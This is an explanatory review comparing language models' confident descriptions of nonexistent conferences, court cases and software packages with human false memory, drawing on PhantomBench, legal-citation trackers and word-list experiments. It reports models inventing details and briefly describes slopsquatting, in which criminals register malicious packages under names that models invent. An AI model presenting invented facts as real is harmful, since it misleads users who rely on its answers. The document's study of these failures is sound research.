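# Why language models confidently recall things that never existed: the comparison with human false memory

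## False memory in people and invention in language models

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, sometimes describe in detail things that do not exist. People make a similar error when they remember words they never read or events that never happened. Doctors and psychologists have studied these false memories for more than a century. Researchers have therefore asked whether theories of human memory can explain what the models invent, and whether methods that reduce false memory in people could also help with language models.

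Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, built a collection of more than 60,000 plausible names and terms that refer to nothing. One is a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". Their program made the name by joining "Methods in", a phrase that recurs in the titles of real conferences, to "Intelligent Human", a rarer phrase from the same set of titles. It then searched 3.4 billion documents for the name and found no match. Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with about 12 billion parameters, still described the conference as real. Jung and Gonen also asked the model for the location of the "Delta Air train crash", another of their inventions. It placed the crash in North Tarrytown, New York, and gave it a second name, the "North Tarrytown train disaster".

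Invented names make a cleaner test than obscure real ones. If a model gives the wrong year for a small, real conference, it may have learned the year from a mistaken web page or mixed up two events. Nobody ever wrote down a founding date for the invented "Methods in Intelligent Human", so any date a model gives is made up. Models also invent details more often in reply to presupposing questions, which take the thing's existence for granted (such as "Where did it take place?"), than when a user asks outright whether the thing exists.

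### How a model holds facts

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. During training, a program runs the model over text and checks each prediction against the token that follows. If the model gave that token the probability *p*, its error is −log *p*. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives an error of about 0.11. The program then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

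A language model picks up facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. Many documents say that the capital of Australia is Canberra, and training on each one adjusts the weights to make "Canberra" more probable in that position. The fact is spread across many weights that together produce the right word after many different phrasings, rather than stored in a table with a row for Australia. Researchers call this store parametric memory. Facts that the training text repeats often leave a stronger trace than rare ones, and Jung and Gonen cite earlier work in which models fabricated more about a subject the less often it appeared in their training data.

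A database with no entry for a conference returns "no match", but a language model performs the same calculation on every input and always produces probabilities for the next token. After a name that resembles a conference title, the likely tokens are those that usually follow such titles. Developers use further training, on example conversations and on ratings of answers, to make "I have no record of this" a more likely continuation where it is appropriate, but the model still generates that reply through the same calculation as any other.

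The other place where a model can find information is its context, the text it can read while answering, which includes the user's question, the conversation so far, and any documents or search results that the surrounding software adds. If a user pastes in the programme of a real conference, the model can read the date there. This doesn't change the weights, so the date is gone in a new conversation without the programme. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* that newer chatbots can save some information about a user between sessions, but this is a separate and explicit store. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots which search the web before answering often decline to describe the invented names, probably because the search finds nothing. Unlike a gap in the weights, an empty search result is text that the model can read.

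### False recall, false recognition and confabulation

Psychologists distinguish several kinds of memory error. In false recall, a person produces an item they never encountered, such as a word that wasn't on a list they studied. In false recognition, the person is shown that word and says it was on the list. Both happen to everyone, according to *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, a 2023 review, whereas researchers have associated confabulation mostly with clinical groups.

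Confabulation is a false account that a person gives in place of a missing memory, without intending to deceive. Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, describes C, a 61-year-old man who drank a bottle of whisky a day and had developed Korsakoff syndrome, a severe memory loss caused by a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1). In the early 2000s, C gave the year as 1976 and his age as 42. He said that his brother had emigrated, although his brother was visiting him every week. After about ten weeks in hospital, he said he had been there for two days. Doctors also asked him questions to which the proper answer was "I don't know", and he answered one by saying that Marilyn Monroe's father had been a chauffeur.

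The chauffeur is the reply that most resembles Gemma's train crash. But much of what C said had once been true. He claimed to have worked as an aircraft technician the year before, a job he had actually done thirty years earlier. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, report that this is the usual pattern. Patients mostly recall habits and repeated events from their own lives as single, specific episodes. Bizarre or fantastic stories made up less than 5% of the confabulations in the studies they summarise. The typical confabulation is therefore plausible, and a listener who does not know the patient cannot detect it. One patient, MG, told a radiologist that he had brought a friend to the neurology department, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed MG's own symptoms and sent him for a scan. The radiologist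 suspected nothing, although the friend did not exist.

Clinicians also distinguish spontaneous confabulation from provoked confabulation, which occurs in response to questions. A language model's invented answers about nonexistent conferences are closer to the provoked kind.

Scholars disagree about whether a confabulation has to be false. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, prefers definitions based on evidence, in which a person confabulates by telling a story that they believe but that the relevant evidence does not support. Such a story can be true by accident. One definition that Bortolotti quotes, from the psychologists Coltheart and Turner, covers anyone who cannot answer a question but, with no intention to deceive, answers anyway instead of saying "I don't know". The disagreement hardly matters for nonexistent things, since an unsupported detail about a conference that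 never took place is also false.

The condition about intent is harder to apply to software because it assumes a speaker who sincerely believes the story. Doctors can often see that belief in what patients do. Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, describes a retired psychiatrist, hospitalized after a ruptured aneurysm, who repeatedly walked out of therapy sessions because she was convinced she had patients to see. A chatbot's written reply offers no comparable evidence of belief. A workable definition for models, which leaves belief out, is that a model confabulates when it gives details of something it has no record of.

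### "Hallucination" or "confabulation"

Computer scientists commonly call these errors "hallucinations", a word that now covers almost any fluent output that is false or unsupported. In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception without an external stimulus, such as hearing a voice when nobody is speaking. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that a language model has no sensory experience and so cannot mistake a false perception for a real one. Instead, it makes things up, which psychiatry calls "confabulation". They concede that this word is less familiar and less evocative.

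In June 2026, de Boer and colleagues argued for the same change. They would keep "hallucination" for speech-recognition programs such as OpenAI's Whisper, which sometimes transcribes words that nobody spoke, because such programs at least have an incoming signal to misread. They also don't count it as confabulation when a model repeats an error from its training text, because the error came from the text and the model had no gap to fill.

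The word "confabulation" may well imply consciousness, although Smith and colleagues count it as an advantage that it does not. Dalla Barba and La Corte explain confabulation as a distortion of "temporal consciousness", the awareness that lets people place events in their own past, present and future. The word avoids suggesting that a model perceives, but it suggests that the model remembers and takes its invention for a memory, which the choice of a term cannot settle.

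Other writers reject both words. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* defends "bullshit", meaning speech that is indifferent to truth. On this view, a chatbot producing humanlike text is bullshitting even when what it says is true, so its false statements don't come from a special failure of memory. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject all three terms, even as metaphors, because they think the human mind is the wrong place to look for an understanding of chatbot errors. This is a serious objection to borrowing vocabulary, but a weaker one to borrowing hypotheses, because an experiment can show whether a factor that produces false memories in people also produces inventions in a model, whatever one calls the result.

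*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a 2024 paper, uses "confabulation" more narrowly, for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that determines the random choices made in generating text). In its example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct variant of a protein and sometimes another variant, although the instructions are identical. A model that gave "Methods in Intelligent Human" the same false founding date every time would be confabulating only in the broader sense. Work on nonexistent things needs that broader sense, since a consistent invention misleads the user just as much as an arbitrary one.

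### Three claims inside one comparison

People who compare model errors with human false memory may be claiming that the errors look alike, that they have similar causes, or that similar remedies work on them. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

De Boer and colleagues discuss a trick question that shows why similar errors need not have similar causes: how many animals of every species did Moses bring aboard the Ark? People and language models both tend to answer "two" without hesitation, although the Ark was Noah's. A person might know the story but fail to notice the wrong name, or might notice it and answer the question the speaker evidently meant. A model might produce "two" because that number so often follows sentences about animals and the Ark in its training text. Since the answer is the same in each case, a researcher would have to vary the question to tell these explanations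 apart, for instance by replacing Moses with a figure who resembles Noah less, and see whether the errors of people and models rise and fall together.

de Boer and colleagues themselves claim only the likeness of the errors. They place the similarity in observable behaviour, the filling of gaps with something coherent, and call the underlying mechanisms "fundamentally different". Confabulating patients have suffered a breakdown in the processes that check where a memory came from, when the event happened, or whether the account is plausible. Language models, on their account, have no episodic memory or executive control that could break down. They do suggest common ground at a more abstract level, where brains and models both make predictions under uncertainty and go wrong when prior expectation outweighs the evidence. So general a description would fit almost any system that draws inferences.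 It gives little help in predicting which questions will produce an invention.

A shared cause would not guarantee a shared remedy either. Suppose that a person and a model both invent details because neither checks where an idea came from. A therapist can ask the person to think back to when they learned it, but the same instruction may do nothing for a model whose training left no record of when it learned anything. Errors with different causes can also share a remedy, since looking a name up in a reliable source will correct a patient, a forgetful student or a chatbot. De Boer and colleagues pair several treatments with software techniques. In reality testing, for example, a therapist teaches patients to ask whether an experience makes sense and whether other people share it. They liken this to having a model re-examine its own output or having several models criticise one another's answers.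 They offer these pairings as analogies and do not test them.

### Memory for a list and knowledge of the world

The main obstacle to the comparison is that the two sets of studies test different kinds of memory. Psychologists distinguish episodic memory, or memory of particular events in one's own life, from semantic memory, or general knowledge. Most people know that Paris is the capital of France but don't remember learning it. *Ecological validity of don’t remember and don’t know*, a 2023 study, makes the same point about test materials: people probably don't remember when or where they learned the answers to general knowledge questions.

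Most laboratory experiments on false memory test episodic memory. A participant studies a list of words and later has to decide whether "window" was among them. The participant knows that windows exist, so the only question is whether the word was on the list. With "Methods in Intelligent Human", the question is whether such a thing exists at all.

Researchers can make the test of a language model more like the human word-list experiment, but each way of doing so leaves a difference. They can put a word list in the model's context and then ask about it, but the model can still read the list while it answers, like a participant who kept the sheet of paper. Or they can train the model on the list, so that the words affect its weights. The model can then no longer read the list, but it has no memory of the training session as an event, whereas a human participant remembers sitting down to study.

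The clinical evidence makes the obstacle larger. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, a clinical trial from 2017, describes confabulated memories as always concerning the patient's own past or future plans. "Always" is too strong, because an earlier patient of Kopelman's, AB, confabulated about general knowledge too. But Dalla Barba and La Corte likewise find that knowledge of impersonal facts usually stays relatively intact. Kopelman gives scores for C, for AB and for healthy people of similar age on a standard set of questions, where a higher score means more confabulation:

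| Type of question | C | AB | Healthy controls (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the person's own life | 11 | 15.3 | 0 |
| Own life, proper answer "I don't know" | 5 | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| General knowledge | 2 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| General knowledge, proper answer "I don't know" | 1 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

The patients confabulated far more than the controls on questions about their own lives. They confabulated no more than the controls on general-knowledge questions that called for "I don't know", which are the nearest equivalent to asking a model about an invented conference. The question about Marilyn Monroe's father was one of these, so C's reply about a chauffeur, which looked most like a chatbot's invention, was the sort of answer that people without brain damage also gave. With only two patients and two controls, the small difference in the last row means little, but the scores do suggest that healthy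 people answering general-knowledge questions may be a better match for language models than patients with Korsakoff syndrome.

The obstacle is greater for some theories of false memory than for others. One theory is that people remember a word that was not presented because related words bring it to mind. This requires only links between ideas, which a model's weights could contain without any memory of an occasion. Another theory is that people confuse the sources of their memories. For that to happen in a model, it would need some trace of where its information came from.

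## How often models describe things that do not exist

Any theory of why language models describe nonexistent things has to fit the measurements of how often they do it and which questions lead them to it. Researchers can measure this by asking a model about something invented, such as a conference that never took place. Any date or place the model gives for the conference is wrong, so a researcher can mark the answers without knowing anything about conferences. The researcher does have to confirm that no conference has that name and judge whether the model answered as if the conference were real.

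### How PhantomBench works

To build PhantomBench, Jung and Gonen drew on 17 sets of real names and terms from medicine, science, law, public events and creative works. Their program made names for events and works by joining parts of real ones, such as "Battle for" and "Wagner" to make "Battle for Wagner". For technical terms, it cut real words at a common prefix or suffix and joined the beginning of one to the end of another, turning "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule". It then replaced half of the words in a real term with these made-up words, so "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry".

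The program produced 109,573 candidates and searched for each one, in four capitalization patterns, in Dolma, a public collection of 2.6 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, books and computer code. It discarded the 31,001 candidates (28%) that occurred there at least once. Nearly a fifth of the discarded names occurred more than a thousand times, so recombining parts of real names often yields another real name. Jung and Gonen then removed some of the names that shared a recurring phrase. This left 36,901 terms and 25,510 names of events, works and places.

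They asked the models four types of question about each name: whether it exists ("Is 'X' a real event?"), what it means, when it happened or began, and where. For a smaller set of terms, they also asked about the term's origin, uses and related ideas.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, sorted the replies into abstentions and answers. Its instructions defined abstention broadly, to include any reply that expressed uncertainty, pointed out a problem with the question, asked for more context, or answered a corrected question instead. Four people sorted 120 of the same replies, and Gemini agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

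The fabrication rate is then

fabrication rate = (1/*N*) × Σ 1[reply *i* is not an abstention]

where *N* is the number of replies, and the bracket equals 1 if the reply treats the thing as real and 0 if it does not. A model that abstains on 840 of 1,000 questions has a rate of 160/1,000, or 16%. A plain "yes" to an existence question counts as much as a paragraph of false history.

### Questions that take existence for granted

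Jung and Gonen ran six fairly small open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, on the whole collection. Their average fabrication rate was 16.2% on direct questions about existence and 33.4% on questions about meaning. The results for each model also give averages of 22.0% for dates and 28.7% for places. On a sample of 1,200 invented events, works and places, the researchers tested larger and commercial models as well. Some of those fabrication rates, in percent, were:

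| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.5 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 16.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8.0 | 23.5 | 33.4 | 43.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 86.0 | 77.3 | 85.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B (low effort) | 4.7 | 61.5 | 56.2 | 80.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2 | 38.0 | 25.7 | 34.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.0 | 30.8 | 14.3 | 27.7 |

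GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, has the widest gap. It accepted fewer than 5% of the names when asked whether they were real, but treated about 80% as real when asked where they were. So for at least 75% of the names, it declined to confirm that the thing existed but answered a question about the thing's location as if it did. A false sense of recognition cannot easily explain this on its own, because a name that seems familiar should seem familiar under either question.

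One possible explanation is the training text. People who write "Where did it take place?" are nearly always writing about something that took place, so a location is the likely continuation. But people often ask "Is it real?" about things that aren't real. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception to the effect, fabricating less on dates and places than on existence.

When asked about technical terms, models fabricated more about origins, uses and related ideas than about dates and places. Jung and Gonen suggest this is because a question about a date allows only a narrow range of answers, while almost any plausible sentence can pass as an answer about how a term is used.

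### Larger models and reasoning models

Across the full collection of questions, the fabrication rate was 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B, 33.9% for Mistral 7B, 9.1% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. The models are similar in size, so their training must account for much of the difference. Some of the low rates reflect general caution. Jung and Gonen also asked about common, real things, and the three models that abstained most on invented names tended to abstain more on the real ones too. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have a fabrication rate of zero, so the rate means little without a measure of how the model responds to questions about real things.

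Larger models do not reliably fabricate less. In the Qwen 3 family, the fabrication rate on "where" questions about invented entities fell from 33.3% at 1.7 billion parameters to 16.1% at 14 billion, then rose to 43.1% at 32 billion. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model fabricated meanings for 50.9% of invented terms, compared with 26.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model, but the two come from different releases and may differ in more than size.

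Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did well on existence questions and badly on the rest. DeepSeek-R1 32B accepted 15.2% of the invented entities as real but fabricated meanings for 66.8% of them. More reasoning appeared to help GPT-OSS 20B. When Jung and Gonen raised its effort setting from low to medium, its fabrication rate on "where" questions about entities fell from 80.4% to 67.5%. But the rate covers only finished answers, and at medium effort the model reached the length limit before finishing about half of them. The names it was still reasoning about may have been ones it would have got wrong, or ones on which it would eventually have abstained. At high effort it finished too few answers for Jung and Gonen to report a rate.

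Newer commercial models have improved unevenly. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash, the rate of invented dates for entities fell from 37.8% to 14.3%, but the rate of invented meanings for technical terms rose from 33.2% to 41.6%.

### Rare real things and doubtful invented ones

Users ask about obscure real things more often than about randomly recombined names, so Jung and Gonen compared invented names with rare ones, which occur at most 15 times in Dolma, and with common ones, which occur at least 500 times. They calculated how often models abstained from answering for 64 combinations of model, question type and set of names. Abstention rates for invented names had a correlation of 0.777 with those for rare names and 0.306 with those for common names. Squaring these correlations shows that abstention on rare names accounts for about 60% of the variation in abstention on invented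 ones, and abstention on common names for about 9%. The difference is large, although the 64 combinations are not independent because they come from only eight models.

Models also worded their abstentions similarly for invented and rare names, tending to express uncertainty or suggest another name in much the same proportions. With common names, they more often assumed the thing existed and replied that it had no particular date or place. The results suggest that models treat an invented name much like a real name they have learned very little about.

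Models also fabricated slightly more about invented names that more closely resembled the real names the program had made them from, with a correlation of 0.21.

An abstention can contain inventions. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found that 23 made specific claims about related things. Eleven of those 23, or about one in six of all the abstentions in this small sample, contained something false. Mistral 7B, for example, replied that the "Delta Air train crash" was not a widely known incident, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport on 1 November 2017. Jung and Gonen mark this collision as an invention too, but the reply counts as an abstention in the fabrication rate. The published rates therefore understate how much false information users receive.

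Some of the names may refer to real things, because Dolma contains text only up to 2023 and a real thing may be missing from it or appear under another spelling. Jung and Gonen used Gemini to search the web for 2,260 of their names, and it classified 104 (4.6%) as real. A separate check found close variants of 156 names (6.9%) in Dolma, although some of the variants meant something else. Removing either group changed none of the rates by more than 1.7 percentage points. Mislabelled names therefore add little error to the averages, but they are a bigger problem for anyone studying a single name.

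Researchers who need only a few dozen names can check each one. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), a study of beliefs that researchers install in models, used made-up names such as "Rhaela Durcett" and "Dornwick Plateau" and searched the web for every one. It also dropped five candidates, four of them made-up names, that Llama 3.3 70B could not correctly classify as real or unreal. This makes sense in a study that needs clear cases to start from, but in a test of fabrication it would remove the names that mislead the model.

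### The newest models

Jung and Gonen tested 23 models, but none from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI, GPT-OSS 20B. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, includes the strongest models of late 2026, but its questions are about real facts. A wrong answer about a real law or medicine therefore counts as a hallucination, whether the model made it up, confused two facts or learned an error. For the original *AA-Omniscience*, a language model wrote 6,000 questions in six domains from academic and industry sources.

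The company defines its hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to give a correct answer, so it doesn't show how often users will see false answers. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, at 4%. The small model LFM3-1.7B is next at 8%, which is possible because a model that answers few questions correctly can still have a low rate if it abstains on the others.

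Claude Fable 5.2, from Anthropic, has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones), at 67. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and gave a partial answer or none to about 9%. Its hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, is roughly 12/21, or 57%. An earlier model, Claude Fable 5, had a similar profile, ranking first for accuracy and fifteenth for avoiding hallucination, according to *Behold Mythos!*.

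Both measures have improved during 2026. In April, Artificial Analysis reported a highest accuracy of 57% and a lowest hallucination rate of 17%. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the rise in accuracy came on a harder test. The change also makes the two hallucination rates harder to compare.

Developers also report on hallucination in system cards, the testing documents they publish with new models. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a separate test for false premises, which is the test most similar to a presupposing question. Its September card for Mythos 5.1 describes the usual trade-off on factual questions that a model answers without looking anything up. Anthropic reports that the new model abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, which left its net score slightly lower.

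OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests for hallucination using cases that users had flagged. The test therefore focuses on errors people noticed, and it may miss descriptions of nonexistent things that were convincing enough for nobody to flag. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained to Fortune (2026) that the card contains "barely any details" about this test and omits even the number of items. None of these figures measures how often models describe things that do not exist, and a model could improve on all of them while still giving dates for invented conferences.

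### Fake court cases and software packages

In PhantomBench, the researcher supplies an invented name and the model responds as if it were real, which resembles false recognition. In courts and in programming, the model itself usually produces the nonexistent item, which is closer to false recall.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about material made up by AI, typically citations of cases that never existed. It mostly leaves out allegations and includes decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on such material. The database held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025). By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). *100 UK AI Hallucination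 Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) counted 100 cases in the United Kingdom by late October, including suspected ones.

New cases have slowed. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the unfinished fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and doesn't think the total is very high. Courts take time to rule on a filing, so the latest counts may still rise. The counts are also a poor measure of how often models invent cases, since nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, how many false citations they removed before filing, or how many the courts missed.

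Web search does not always prevent models from describing things that do not exist. A senior Crown prosecutor in England cited a nonexistent case in the High Court, and the Guardian understood that it came from an AI response during an internet search, according to a passage quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026).

Inventions can be measured more cleanly in software because official registries list every available package (a bundle of code that programmers can install by name). Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models 39,969 programming questions from an earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues and extracted the package names from the replies. A name counted as invented if it was not in the registry when the model generated it. To check this, Churilov queried the live registries by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart,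 and looked up when each existing package had first appeared.

In Churilov's test of five models, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions were invented. In Spracklen and colleagues' study of 2024 models, the averages were 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. Open models may have caught up, since the one in Churilov's test, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8%. The lowest rate for a commercial model hardly changed, from 3.59% in the 2024 group to 3.63% in the new one. All five of the new models date from before April 2026, so later ones may do better. Still, the lack of progress in this period suggests that search tools and more careful lawyers, as well as better models, may have contributed to the decline in fake court citations.

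All five models invented the same 104 names, so these errors are not random. Criminals can exploit this by registering a malicious package under a name that models tend to invent and waiting for programmers to install it. Programmers call this "slopsquatting". Churilov found that people had registered only about 1% of the invented names within six months, but at least 23 of the names had previously hosted malicious software.

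Such registrations also complicate the test, because a name that a model invented can later become the name of something real. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) studied small coding models that run on a user's own computer. It found that half of the names the models invented already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages in PyPI, the main Python registry, so checking only whether a package exists would miss them.

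Researchers can also mistakenly count a real thing as an invention. An earlier version of Churilov's study relied on old package lists and reported 127 invented names common to all five models. Of these, 26 were correct. The name a program uses to load a package can differ from its name in the registry. Python programmers, for instance, write "import cv2" to load the package opencv-python. The corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth, a much larger change than Jung and Gonen found when they removed their doubtful names.

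### People who claim to know invented terms

Psychologists have also tested people with invented terms, and they call claiming to know such terms overclaiming. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, asked people to rate their knowledge of personal finance and their familiarity with a list of financial terms, some of which, such as "pre-rated stocks", did not exist. People who rated their own financial knowledge more highly claimed more knowledge of the nonexistent terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. The effect was specific to the subject, so people who thought they knew a lot about biology overclaimed about biology in particular.

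In another experiment, the researchers warned participants that some of the terms were fictitious, but the warning did not weaken the link between self-rated knowledge and overclaiming. This is evidence that self-described experts are not just bluffing, because the warning gives a bluffer a reason to be careful. It seems more likely that the terms felt familiar to them.

A correlation doesn't show whether feeling expert causes overclaiming, so Atir and colleagues gave people either an easy or a difficult geography quiz. The easy quiz made people feel more knowledgeable and led them to claim familiarity with more nonexistent places, according to the abstract quoted in MindBlog's *Overclaiming* (2015). People learn little geography from an easy quiz, so the change in confidence must have caused the effect. The British Psychological Society concludes that experts can find it difficult to recognise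 the limits of their knowledge.

If specialised language models behaved like self-described experts, they would fabricate more in their own field than the general models on which developers based them. Jung and Gonen compared three such pairs on invented medical or legal terms:

| Field | General model | Rate | Specialised model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B | 90.1% | MedGemma 4B | 47.2% |
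| Medicine | Mistral 7B | 66.8% | BioMistral 7B | 76.0% |
| Law | Mistral 7B | 63.8% | SaulLM 7B | 89.7% |

Two of the three specialised models fit the human pattern, but MedGemma goes strongly against it. Even the two that fit are weak evidence for a shared cause, because overclaiming in people depended on how much they thought they knew, and Jung and Gonen did not measure anything comparable in the models. Further training on medical or legal text changes a model's actual knowledge. It could also weaken a tendency to abstain that earlier training had produced, without anything like a feeling of expertise.

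The questions also differ. Atir and colleagues asked people whether they knew a term, which is close to PhantomBench's "Have you heard of the term 'X'?", the type of question on which models fabricate least. They did not ask when "pre-rated stocks" began or who introduced them. A closer comparison would ask people questions that assume the term is real, and would ask a model a series of easy or difficult questions in one field before asking it about an invented term. If the easy questions raised the model's fabrication rate, as the easy quiz raised people's claims of knowledge, the resemblance would be much harder to dismiss.

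## Association: how related items call up one that was absent

Every name in PhantomBench recombines parts of real names or words, and most of the questions surround the name with words that usually accompany real things. Material like this misleads people too. In 1894 the psychologist E. A. Kirkpatrick reported that students who had heard words such as "spool", "thimble" and "knife" later also listed "thread", "needle" and "fork". Kirkpatrick thought the spoken words had called up the others, and that the students honestly believed they had heard them all. Psychologists have since run thousands of experiments on this error.

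### The "sleep" list

In the usual version of the experiment, participants hear 15 words: bed, rest, awake, tired, dream, wake, snooze, blanket, doze, slumber, snore, nap, peace, yawn and drowsy. They then write down as many as they can remember. Many of them write "sleep", which is related to all 15 words but was not on the list. Psychologists call the missing word the critical lure and the procedure the DRM task, after James Deese, Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott.

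Deese wanted to predict which wrong words people would add when recalling a list. In 1959 he tested 36 lists of 12 words, each built around a missing word. How often participants wrote down the missing word varied widely between lists, with 42% writing down "needle" after its list and nobody writing down "butterfly" after its own.

Few psychologists followed this up until 1995, when Roediger and McDermott repeated the experiment with six of Deese's most effective lists. Participants were told not to guess, but still wrote down the critical lure 40% of the time, about as often as they recalled words from the middle of a list. In a recognition test afterwards, they accepted 84% of the lures and 86% of the words they had really heard, but only 2% of unrelated new words. They rated themselves sure about 58% of the lures and 75% of the real words.

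In a second experiment, with more lists of 15 words, false recall rose to 55%. Roediger and McDermott also asked participants to separate words they specifically remembered hearing from words they only knew had been on the list. For lists they had already tried to recall, participants said they remembered hearing 58% of the lures and 57% of the real words, so by their own reports the false memories were as vivid as the true ones.

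The effect is unusually reliable. Coane, McBride and colleagues report in *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm* (2021) that four or five related words are enough to produce it, that it can last for weeks or months, and that it also occurs in Chinese and Japanese. Warning people about the lure beforehand makes the error less common but does not eliminate it.

### Activation and monitoring

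Roediger, McDermott and their colleagues explain the error with activation-monitoring theory, which describes two steps. In the first, hearing "bed" partly activates the ideas that a person associates with beds, including sleep. "Rest" and "tired" activate the idea of sleep again, and by the end of the list it may be as active as if the person had heard the word. This can happen without the person consciously thinking of sleep. In the second step, called monitoring, the person judges whether "sleep" came from the speaker or from their own mind. If monitoring fails, the person reports "sleep" as a word they heard.

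The best evidence for the first step comes from differences between lists. Researchers give people a word such as "bed" and ask for the first word that comes to mind. The proportion who answer "sleep" is the backward associative strength of "bed", called backward because the association runs from the list word back to the lure. Averaged over its 15 words, the "sleep" list has a strength of 0.43 and the "butterfly" list 0.05. Across 55 lists, false recall ranged from 1% to 65%. Its correlation with this average was 0.73, so the average accounts for a little over half of the variation. Associations in the other direction, from "sleep" to "bed", did not predict false recall. This follows from activation theory, because participants hear the list words and not the lure.

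Coane and colleagues add that participants still make the error when they divide their attention between the list and another task, which suggests that activation takes little effort. Monitoring does take effort, and younger adults and people with a larger working memory, who tend to be better at it, make fewer errors.

Association alone cannot fully explain how often people falsely recall an absent word. The words "queen", "crown", "throne" and "palace" are strongly linked to "king", yet only about 10% of people who study a list of such words falsely recall "king". False recall is also lower for lists whose real words people remember well, perhaps because detailed memories of those words make it easier to reject an absent word that lacks such detail.

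Two other theories explain many of the same results. Fuzzy-trace theory holds that people store the general meaning of a list separately from its exact words, and that the lure fits that meaning. Global matching holds that a test word seems familiar to the extent that it resembles everything a person has stored. Coane and colleagues conclude that none of the three theories readily accounts for all the findings.

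### Word-list tests on language models

A language model's weights contain associations like these, since training makes "sleep" more likely near "bed" and "tired". Two groups of researchers have given models the DRM task and got conflicting results.

Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, eight of the 15-word lists. They then asked it to label 48 words as old or new. Half came from the lists, and the others included the lures and words from lists the model had not seen. In one condition the model solved some arithmetic problems before labelling the words, as Roediger and McDermott's participants sometimes did. GPT-4.1 correctly labelled every studied word as old in both conditions.

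de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, tested six open models on 12 lists. They put all the lists in the first message and asked about one word in each of the next 168. They also repeated the test with 30 variations in the wording and layout of the instructions, because such details can change a model's answers. The table shows how often each model called a word old, with the results of Roediger and McDermott's first experiment for comparison:

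| Participants or model | Critical lures | Other unstudied words | Studied words |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (1995) | 84% | 2% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.4% | 5.3% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20.2% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 0% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.1% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2 7B | 31.7% | 32.8% | 98.3% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |

Gemma 2 9B showed the clearest sign of a DRM effect, accepting a fifth of the lures and none of the other new words. Qwen2 7B accepted more lures than any other model, but it accepted unrelated words just as readily, so association does not explain its errors. The three larger models made almost no errors. De Langis and colleagues conclude that larger models are not susceptible to this kind of false memory.

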